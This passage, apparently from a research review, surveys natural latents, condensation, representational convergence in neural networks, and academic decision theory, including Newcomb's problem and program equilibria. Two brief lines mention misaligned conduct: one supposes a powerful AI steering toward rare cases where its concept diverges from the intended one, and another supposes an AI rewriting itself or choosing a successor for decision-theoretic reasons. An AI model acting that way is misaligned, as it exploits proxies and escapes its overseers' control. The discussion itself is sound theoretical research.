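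For example, suppose a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. Two people each see 100 different flips of it. Each guesses 0.7 if they see more than 50 heads, guesses 0.3 if they see fewer, and picks at random if they see exactly 50. When the bias is 0.3, the chance of more than 50 heads is about 0.000009, and the chance of exactly 50 is about 0.000013. Half of those ties lead to a wrong guess, so each person guesses wrong about once in 64,000 tries, and at least one of them does so about once in 32,000.

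The bias therefore comes very close to meeting the redundancy condition. Each person starts with one bit of uncertainty about it and has, on average, about 0.00006 bits left after 100 flips. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 70 heads will expect about 70 in the other person's flips too, but someone who knows the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the other person's flips from those 70 heads.

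One person's guess is also a natural latent, to a good approximation. Given the guess, the two sets of flips share less than 0.0003 bits of information, and the other person could nearly always work out the guess. The guess and the coin's bias almost completely determine each other, even though the guess is only a thought in someone's head.

The example works because the two possible biases are far apart. If they were 0.49 and 0.51, each person would misjudge the bias about 42% of the time, and the bias would not be a natural latent for these flips. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case where the bias can be anything from 0 to 1. Their latent variable is the side that comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only a second batch of 1,000 has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that is, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

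Whether a variable is a natural latent also depends on how one divides the system into parts. No single roll of a die reveals its bias, so the bias is not redundant across 1,000 separate rolls. But if the first 500 rolls are one part and the last 500 are the other, each part gives a good estimate of the bias. For a gas in equilibrium, temperature is an approximate natural latent when the parts are chunks big enough to have a measurable temperature and far enough apart that chaos has removed every other connection between them.

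Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be calculated from each part of the system, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known.

### Translating between two minds

The main theorem in *Natural Latents* concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same world. It makes three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob agree on how to pick out two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.
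2. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts. They may disagree about the rest of the world.
3. Each agent's latent variable meets the mediation condition.

Suppose Alice wants to be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers. She doesn't know which concept Bob uses. The theorem is that she can be sure if and only if her concept is a natural latent variable.

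If Alice's latent variable is natural, it can be worked out from each part of the world, so it is information the parts share. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything the parts share, so it must be possible to work out Alice's from Bob's.

For the other direction, Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent variable, since someone who knows *X*<sub>1</sub> has nothing left to learn about it from *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could also have used *X*<sub>2</sub>, so Alice's latent variable must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> too. Together, these two requirements amount to the redundancy condition.

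The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Someone who knows Bob's latent variable has at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where ε<sub>med</sub> is the error in Bob's mediation and ε<sub>red</sub> is the error in Alice's redundancy. For the coin with two possible biases, the limit is about 0.00013 bits if Bob's mediation is exact. For the coin that can have any bias, it is about 0.12 bits.

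If Alice's and Bob's concepts are both natural, each determines the other, even if Bob's contains a great deal that Alice's does not. The agents then have the same concept in different forms. Ontology identification, problem 6 on MIRI's list, seems to require this kind of guarantee.

Wentworth thinks approximate concepts are good enough for alignment if they are robust. If a score is always within ε of an option's true value, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Disasters happen when the score is badly wrong somewhere and a powerful optimiser finds that place. His example is the Soviet factory that was given a target for the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones.

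The theorem's error terms are averages, however, so two concepts could agree in almost every situation that Alice and Bob expect and differ completely in a rare one. A powerful AI pursuing a goal might bring about such a situation, so a small average error doesn't provide the robustness that Wentworth asks for.

The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent variable were an encrypted copy of *X*<sub>1</sub>, Alice's would still be a function of it, but she might never be able to decrypt it. The theorem doesn't show that a real mind will have a latent variable that meets the mediation condition, either. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in minds that have to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that is enough to make the prediction. They present this as an intuition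 and have not proved it.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept, but a mind has many, some broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label. The goal is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible.

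In a good condensation, a clerk can answer a typical question from a few notebooks, and information that several answers share gets its own notebook. A compressed file, by contrast, is short but usually unreadable until someone unpacks all of it.

In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example in which a coin flip selects a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two options for that topic, such as "cat" and "dog" for animals. The topic carries one bit and each word choice carries another, for a total of four. The table shows how many bits a clerk must fetch under three ways of storing them.

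| Question | Least possible | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, for all three words | Topic stored once for words 2 and 3, word 1 stored whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that treats the topic as a concept applying to all three words achieves the minimum for every question.

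Eisenstat proved that any two systems of concepts that come close enough to the minimum must approximately correspond. If both reach the minimum exactly, each concept in one system, together with all the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. If they only come close, some of the information may be in a neighbouring concept instead, and the match is looser.

The two theories are closely related. Gillen and Chiang (2026) proved in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that any natural latent can be used to construct a condensation, with about twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations. Its value can be worked out from all the observations but one, though not necessarily from a single observation. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the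 one for condensation.

Condensation has equally demanding conditions. It achieves the minimum exactly only if each concept can be read from any one of the observations it applies to. Some data cannot meet this condition even approximately. One example is two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three determine the other, so together they contain only two bits of information. But no two share any information, so if a clerk is to fetch only one bit for any single question, each question needs its own notebook, and answering all three means fetching three bits. One notebook holding both flips would answer all three questions with two bits, but the clerk would then have to fetch both bits even for a single question.

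Demski regards condensation as progress but not as a good model of thinking. It doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and its rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching label is artificial, although the theorems depend on it.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) says the theory needs less artificial examples and describes cases it doesn't yet handle well. One is a random walk, in which a point repeatedly moves one step up or down at random. One person might summarise the walk by its position at the halfway mark, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide it at slightly different times. Both summaries are sensible, but it takes a few variables from one to nearly determine each variable in the other. A picture of a tree raises a similar problem, because a large branch is partly a detail of the tree and partly evidence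 of the tree's overall shape. If human concepts overlap like this, an AI's concepts might correspond to ours only in groups.

Kirchner has tried the theory on real networks, the largest being GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The experiments used condensation to score methods of extracting concepts from a network's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active. Another was principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the activity varies most.

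On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement over storing each item whole. It also scored best on the opening words of children's stories. Principal component analysis scored best when the network had to recognise which of 50 words was being repeated, because the autoencoder split that one concept into many. The scoring method gives sensible results, but Kirchner did not test the theory's central prediction, that two good systems of concepts will agree.

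### Factored space models

High-level concepts are often exact functions of low-level details. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its molecules. Causal graphs, the standard tool for reasoning about causes, have trouble with such relationships.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, illustrate the problem with a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy measurement of the average. Someone who knows the average can learn nothing more about the measurement from the list, and someone who knows the list can learn nothing more about the measurement from the average, because the list determines the average. Under the rules for reading causal graphs, these two facts would imply that the measurement is unrelated to both the list and the average, which is false. So no causal graph represents the situation exactly.

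A factored space model starts from a set of independent background factors, like separate rolls of dice, and treats every other variable as a function of them, whether it is a low-level detail or a high-level summary such as an average. A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The definition also covers independence given some further fact, but this case is more complicated because learning a fact can make independent factors dependent. For example, if two coins are known to have landed the same way, the result of one determines the result of the other.

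The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. Suppose the factors are two coin flips, and the variables are the result of the first flip and whether the two flips match. If both coins are fair, these variables are statistically independent. But they are not structurally independent, because both of their histories include the first flip. If the second coin is biased, the first flip helps predict whether the two match.

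This lets researchers describe molecules and temperature in a single model, which causal graphs could not do properly. It doesn't specify which of the countless possible high-level variables a mind would choose, so it complements natural latents and condensation.

### Do neural networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to think that minds converge in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have mostly formed the concept. Neural networks contain features that people can recognise. Different networks also seem to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that these representations become more alike as networks become more capable, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

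Their test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model represented most similarly to it, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to its caption. They then counted how many image-caption pairs were on both lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report an overlap of 13.5% on this test, compared with about 1% by chance. When they searched for the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap dropped to 0.8%.

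Some drop in overlap is expected, because finding the same ten items among 15 million is a much stricter test. The overlap held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed on the stricter test. In a large collection, the nearest image to a photograph of a car might be another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same make of car in any pose. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

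Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores go up as networks get bigger, even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate the scores expected by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items were neighbours.

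Later studies suggest that the degree of convergence depends on which models one compares and how. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the earlier comparison changed both the scale and the kind of structure it measured. It finds that when one measures only relationships between items, agreement between vision and language models survives the correction at both scales and generally increases with capability. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with one another and reports strong agreement on the overall arrangement of sentences but weaker agreement on which sentences are neighbours.

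More capable models may not close the remaining gap. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that images and text contain different information. They tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Language models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time and vision models less than 45% of the time, perhaps because a few photographs cannot convey what a country is. A linear map from one model's concepts to the other's would have to preserve every analogy, so no exact linear map exists.

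The most recent results are somewhat more favourable to convergence. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap rose above 30% when they used images with detailed captions written by people. Language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also agreed more with vision models, with a correlation of 0.66 on this data but only 0.26 with short machine-written captions. Even so, the overlap was still below the 50% or so reached by two models trained on the same kind of data, and skill at mathematics did not predict agreement with vision models.

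This is roughly what one would expect if natural latents exist. The translation theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. A caption and its photograph share only the information the writer chose to mention, so disagreement about everything else is no evidence against the hypothesis.

But the agreement isn't strong evidence for it either. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to record, so the networks may share human concepts because people put those concepts in the data. None of these measures tests for mediation or redundancy. A better test would be to train various networks on recordings of physical systems and see whether they all represent the same quantities. Wentworth and Lorell have proposed similar research.

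### Has the theory been oversold?

The most thorough critique of the research is *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023). They formally proved several results that Wentworth had only sketched, including the Telephone Theorem, but doubted that his theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether minds share concepts. Almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major experiments.

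They also thought several of his central claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed. He admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in one place and had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that conserved information would be simple. He no longer thought this was clearly true, and it might not be true in general.

Soon afterwards, Soares, who had studied the work the year before, judged it more harshly. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. Soares had made the argument about gases himself, so he was probably complaining that the mathematics added little to it.

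The 2025 paper answers part of this criticism. It states its assumptions, proves its theorems and bounds the errors, and readers can accept the result without taking the intuition about physics on trust. The complaint about experiments still stands, because the paper's only numerical example is a coin and other people carried out the neural network studies for other purposes.

Readers of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's annual research plans, raised further doubts. One compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. This reader thought that many different ideas go into having good concepts, and that natural latents explain only some very simple cases.

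### Are human values natural abstractions?

Wentworth's plan to redirect an AI towards one of its own concepts will work only if natural concepts include the ones people care about, not just ones like temperature. The reader who doubted that love and humour would be natural for an AI also had a deeper worry, that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that may depend on how human minds work. An AI given today's concept of love might develop it in a direction no human would. To avoid this, the AI's goal might have to be something like "what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer", a concept the reader doubted an AI would learn without being taught.

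The theory allows a partial answer, because humans are part of the world that an AI studies, and their values show up in what they say, buy, forbid and grieve over. If each of these were enough to reveal the same values, an AI might form a concept of those values even if its own mind were nothing like a human's. But nobody has shown that human values are redundant in this way, and even if someone did, the objection about how they change would remain.

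Another reader questioned whether one could install a new goal at all. If someone on a desert island had their brain edited so that they would spend the next fifty years on one problem in number theory, they would eventually ask why they were doing it, and their old habits and interests would return. Removing the ability to ask such questions might also remove the ability to do mathematics. A third participant replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, which suggests that the ability to plan is separate from the goals it serves. The sceptic accepted that people can do this for about ten minutes, but not for years.

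Wentworth points to biology in reply to people who expect minds to be hopelessly tangled. Random mutations can connect almost any gene to almost any other, yet the gene networks of real organisms are full of patterns that biologists can understand. He thinks a system often looks too complex to understand because researchers have chosen the wrong units to describe it. For example, when they assume that each neuron in a neural network stands for one concept, they find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In his view, researchers have to discover the right units and can't simply choose them. This is a good reason to keep looking for structure in neural networks, but it doesn't show that researchers will find human values there.

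### What Wentworth and Lorell say is missing

The basic plan has changed little from year to year. Wentworth and Lorell spent 2023 and 2024 mainly on natural latents, which they think are arguably the only rigorous progress so far on the core problem. *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists what the theory still can't explain about the physical world:

- **Diagrams.** Circuit diagrams, flow charts and most other technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines. Wentworth and Lorell don't know why this format works so widely, or whether it can express every natural abstraction.
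- **Representation.** Natural latents determine what information a summary must contain, but say little about the form it should take.
- **Laws.** The theory may identify pressure and temperature as the right variables for a gas, but it doesn't yield the law that connects them.
- **Details.** Given a high-level description, nobody knows how to generate realistic low-level details efficiently, even for a small region.

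A reader suggested another explanation for the diagrams, that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. No textbook has a diagram showing why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the diagram would need an enormous number of arrows. If this explanation is right, the diagrams people draw partly reflect what human minds can handle, and a mind with a larger working memory might use different ones.

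Even less is known about how networks represent what they learn. Wentworth and Lorell hope to find general rules for how patterns in the data become structures in the network, so that they could inspect a trained network and identify the natural abstractions it has learned. They think singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, will probably be one of the tools, but they describe the problem as wide open. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

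## What has decision theory in universities solved?

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists also study the third problem on MIRI's list, how to choose in a world that contains predictors. University researchers have proved theorems about agents that learn which choices turn out best, programs that read each other's code, and players that predict one another. None of these results provides the general method MIRI was looking for to calculate what would happen if a program did something it does not in fact do. Most of the theorems avoid the need for that calculation.

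### Three theories of choice

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all rank actions by expected utility. They differ in the probability they give to a state of the world *s* when evaluating an action *a*:

- **Evidential:** P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given the news that the agent does *a*.
- **Causal:** P(*s* | do(*a*)), its probability after an imagined intervention that changes the action and whatever the action causes, and nothing else.
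- **Functional:** P(*s* | do(*D* = *a*)), where *D* is the output of the agent's decision procedure. The imagined intervention changes this output wherever the procedure runs, including in a predictor's simulation of the agent.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one. Functional decision theory also recommends taking only the closed box, but its reason is that the forecast depends on the procedure the player is about to use.

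*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed this third theory and claimed that its followers end up richer across a range of such problems. A person can often answer "what would happen if I acted otherwise?" by imagination, but a program needs a rule. Judea Pearl's causal graphs supply one for physical causes, but there is no agreed rule for the output of a procedure. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it outputs something else is like supposing that 7 is even. An agent that handles such suppositions with ordinary logic can conclude that it should take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem.

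The case for a new theory rests on examples where the older ones seem to fail. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give an example against each. In the one against evidential decision theory, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases: the house is sound and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner will not. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying.

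But suppose 1% of houses have termites. Owners disposed to pay receive the letter only when their houses are sound. Counting termite damage, they lose an average of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for owners disposed to refuse. Paying affects who gets the letter but not who has termites, so causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing.

Their example against causal decision theory comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. The agent values survival at $1,000 and can pay $1 to choose a city with a truly random coin, whose result Death cannot predict. The coin gives the agent an even chance of surviving instead of none. But causal decision theory treats Death's location as fixed, so the agent must consider at least one city 50% safe or better. Going there seems to be worth at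 least $500, while using the coin is worth $499, so an agent following the theory refuses the coin.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, so functional decision theory did reach an academic audience. Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that the theory was incomplete. A full version would have to explain what would follow if a procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and when two different procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. They thought the answers to the problems in their paper were clear without these explanations.

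### What philosophers objected to

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on future blackmailers. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz called this "insane", because the person is already being blackmailed. He granted, however, that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises.

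Schwarz also questioned whether followers of functional decision theory do better. They are blackmailed less often but do worse when it happens, so the answer depends on how one measures success. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. It therefore recommends having them, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist would. A commenter replied that the example fails if the father's choice must match the son's, because it then requires an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz answered that he had meant only that the choices would probably match.

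Schwarz's technical objection does more damage to MIRI's project. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the theory in fact recommends taking one box, supposing that it recommends taking two implies that the closed box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. It is also unclear whether the theory's recommendations in other problems stay fixed under this supposition.

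William MacAskill, another philosopher, made a stronger version of the intuitive objection. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted the agent would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option when the agent knows exactly what each will bring.

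Demski replied that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the prediction. Someone disposed to go left pays nothing and burns once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases, while someone disposed to go right always pays $100. Going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10<sup>26</sup>. Another commenter pointed out that the best policy depends on what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the best policy is to go left when there is no bomb and right when there is one, which doesn't conflict with intuition.

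MacAskill had anticipated Demski's standard and thought it gave absurd results. He argued that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that they prefer hummus, should not choose by the old expectation. Demski answered that a policy can respond to new information, and usually should. Choosing whichever sandwich turns out to taste better is the best policy even by the old expectation.

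This dispute is partly about what a decision theory is for. MacAskill wants a standard for judging individual acts, and accepts that the best procedure for an agent to run is a separate question. An AI's designers have to choose a procedure, so the bomb example is a weaker objection to MIRI's project than to functional decision theory as philosophy.

His other objections apply to designers too. A predictor might forecast from the player's nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running the player's procedure, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the argument for taking one never seemed to depend on how she predicts. There may also be no fact about which procedure a physical object runs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two perform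 the same calculation depends on what the minus sign means in that country.

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, partly defends functional decision theory, though he favours causal decision theory. Someone who doesn't know exactly which procedure they use can suppose "my procedure, whatever it is, recommends one box", and this could be true. Only an agent that is certain which mathematical function it computes has to suppose something impossible. People rarely have that certainty, but a program that can read its own source code might, and that is the case MIRI cared about. Kocurek argues that several existing accounts of impossible suppositions could handle it. He leaves open which one to use and how an agent should find the probabilities.

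*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) continues the argument by defending the causal answer to a version of Newcomb's problem that someone could plausibly set up. It builds up to the standard problem through easier cases, including one where the predictor makes the same forecast for every player, and challenges opponents to identify where they begin to disagree. It also argues that if the wealth of one-boxers counts against causal decision theory, it counts equally against functional decision theory in its version of the problem.

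Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to settle what it means for one decision theory to do better than another. He measures a theory by the results it would produce if education or policy made a whole population follow it. He proves that, under certain assumptions, a new "personal decision theory" is optimal by this measure. Agents who follow it maximise their own counterfactual utility, as estimated by a subjective model. The measure makes comparisons between theories more precise, but a program following personal decision theory would still need a way to build the model.

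### Updatelessness and trust in successors

Demski described functional decision theory as an umbrella term that was vague partly by design, and regarded updateless decision theory as the clearer example. The updateless standard is exact for a single player in a game with known rules. The agent follows whichever policy for responding to its possible observations has the highest expected utility under its prior. Demski conceded that this standard doesn't cover games with several players or logical uncertainty.

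The standard also bears on MIRI's fourth problem, trust in a successor. A homeowner who follows evidential decision theory can work out before any letter arrives that refusing is $990 cheaper on average, but that they will pay if the letter comes. An AI in this position would have a reason to rewrite itself, or to hand the decision to a successor that refuses. An updateless agent has no such reason, because its policy is already the best one by the standard it would use to judge a replacement. In their 2025 work on trust, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for general conditions under which an agent would approve of successors that reason as it does.

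The prior is the hard part, because a limited agent starts with poor beliefs about mathematics and has to improve them by calculating. Learning the result of a calculation is a kind of updating, so an agent that uses everything it has learned may lose the benefits of updatelessness. But it chooses badly if it ignores all of it. Nobody has found a general rule for how much of what it has learned the agent should use.

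### Learning which advice pays

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions and sees only the rewards of the options it takes. They don't try to derive the right choice from a description of the problem. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent passes up, so it doesn't require evaluating an impossible supposition.

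One of their examples shows why they took this approach. An agent can choose a safe option that pays 0.5, or a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its code would know which option it was about to take and would then prefer the other, so it could not choose as standard theory requires.

A hypothesis in this theory is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

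1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing the hypothesis by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promises and rewards in those tests grows without limit.

An auction produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids up to the reward it promises, if it can afford to. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis with a bad record eventually gets another chance. Hypothesis number *i* might, for example, receive 1/(*ni*<sup>2</sup>) in round *n*.

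Suppose there are only two hypotheses for the example above. The first recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. It breaks even whenever it wins, so it can bid 0.5 every time. The second recommends the risky option and promises 1. Whenever it wins, the agent takes the risky option and gets nothing, so the hypothesis loses its whole bid. Over a million rounds its allowance adds up to about 3.6, which is enough to win only seven auctions, and the agent takes the safe option in all the others.

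Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such an agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, except in trivial cases, and that slightly more is enough. If an efficient program can identify an option and guarantee its payoff, the agent's average reward is at least that high in the limit. The agent also learns to value unpredictable payoffs at their average. Offered a choice between 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6, if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

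The result about guaranteed payoffs also covers Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, an agent that follows the hypothesis recommending only the closed box receives the promised $1,000,000. Any hypothesis that promises more for taking both boxes loses its wealth, so the agent learns to take only the closed box. It can learn this only because it faces the problem many times, whereas philosophers usually discuss a single encounter.

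Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when two of these agents play each other, their play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include nearly constant cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round. They also include almost constant defection, so the theory doesn't predict that the agents will cooperate.

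The guarantees hold only in the limit and place no useful bound on early mistakes. The agent also has to try out a hypothesis before rejecting it for good, so the theory does not help it avoid errors that are fatal the first time. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs, as logical induction does, and whether the theory could help build better real systems. They did not want to require rational agents to randomise, although random choices would make it easier for an agent to learn about options it does not normally take.

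### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

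*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the earliest cooperative solution to a 1984 paper by McAfee. In this solution, each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If only one does, it defects, and the other player gets at most $1. The solution is fragile because two versions of the program that differ only in their variable names would defect against each other.

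In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described a sturdier program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Let C be the statement that two such programs cooperate with each other. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true. The programs' logic can prove that C is true if it has a proof. Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its successor, then implies that C has a proof, so the two programs cooperate.

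Searching for proofs is slow, and Oesterheld proposed a more practical method in 2019. His program cooperates with some small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after ten levels on average, always in cooperation. The table shows average payoffs, with the program's own first.

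| Opponent | Program that requires identical code | Program that simulates |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | $3.00, $3.00 | $3.00, $3.00 |
| A copy with renamed variables | $1.00, $1.00 | $3.00, $3.00 |
| A program that always defects | $1.00, $1.00 | $0.90, $1.40 |

A player who submits the defector against the simulating program earns $1.40, less than half of what cooperation earns. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends this approach to more players and a wider range of outcomes. Simulating programs can sustain the full range of outcomes that Moshe Tennenholtz established for program games in 2004, but only if they share a source of random numbers.

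These results assume that players can read or run each other's programs, and that the program they see is the one that will act. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* relaxes the first assumption by giving players only a score for how similar their programs are. The theory also treats the person who submits the program, rather than the program itself, as the one making the decision. Because the opponent reads the submission, choosing a different program causes the opponent to behave differently, and ordinary game theory applies. MIRI wanted to know how a program should reason when it makes the choice itself.

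Program games usually have many equilibria, and players who aim for different ones can both lose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) introduces the difficulty with a choice between paying two people $5 each and letting them play Chicken, where each does best by standing firm while the other gives way. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken. A safe Pareto improvement is a change of game that leaves everyone at least as well off however they would have played, and sometimes better off. It reduces the losses from aiming for different equilibria without settling which one the players should aim for.

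Suppose two companies send AI agents to negotiate a contract, and a deadlock leads to a lawsuit that costs each company $10 million. The companies could agree to go to arbitration instead, at $1 million each. But a cheaper deadlock might make the agents more stubborn, and one company could end up with a worse contract. So the companies also instruct their agents to treat arbitration exactly as they would have treated the lawsuit. The agents should then negotiate as before, and the only difference is that a deadlock costs each company $9 million less.

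The guarantee depends on an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally: if two games have the same structure, and neither has an action that is always worse than another, the agents play them in the same way. The paper also studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs themselves "renegotiate" a wasteful outcome into one that is better for both sides. In every version, the companies still have to bargain over who gets the better contract.

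### Players who predict each other

A Bayesian player in a repeated game learns to predict the other players if its prior gives some probability to the strategies they use. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It is the realizability assumption applied to other players, and it is hard to satisfy because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

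Ordinary programs run into a contradiction when each tries to predict the other. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player could work out the other's move and respond to it, at least one would have to be wrong. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles to avoid this contradiction, in work connected with MIRI.

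A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program can ask whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p*, answers no if it is below *p*, and may answer at random if it is exactly *p*. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answers are consistent with the oracle's rules.

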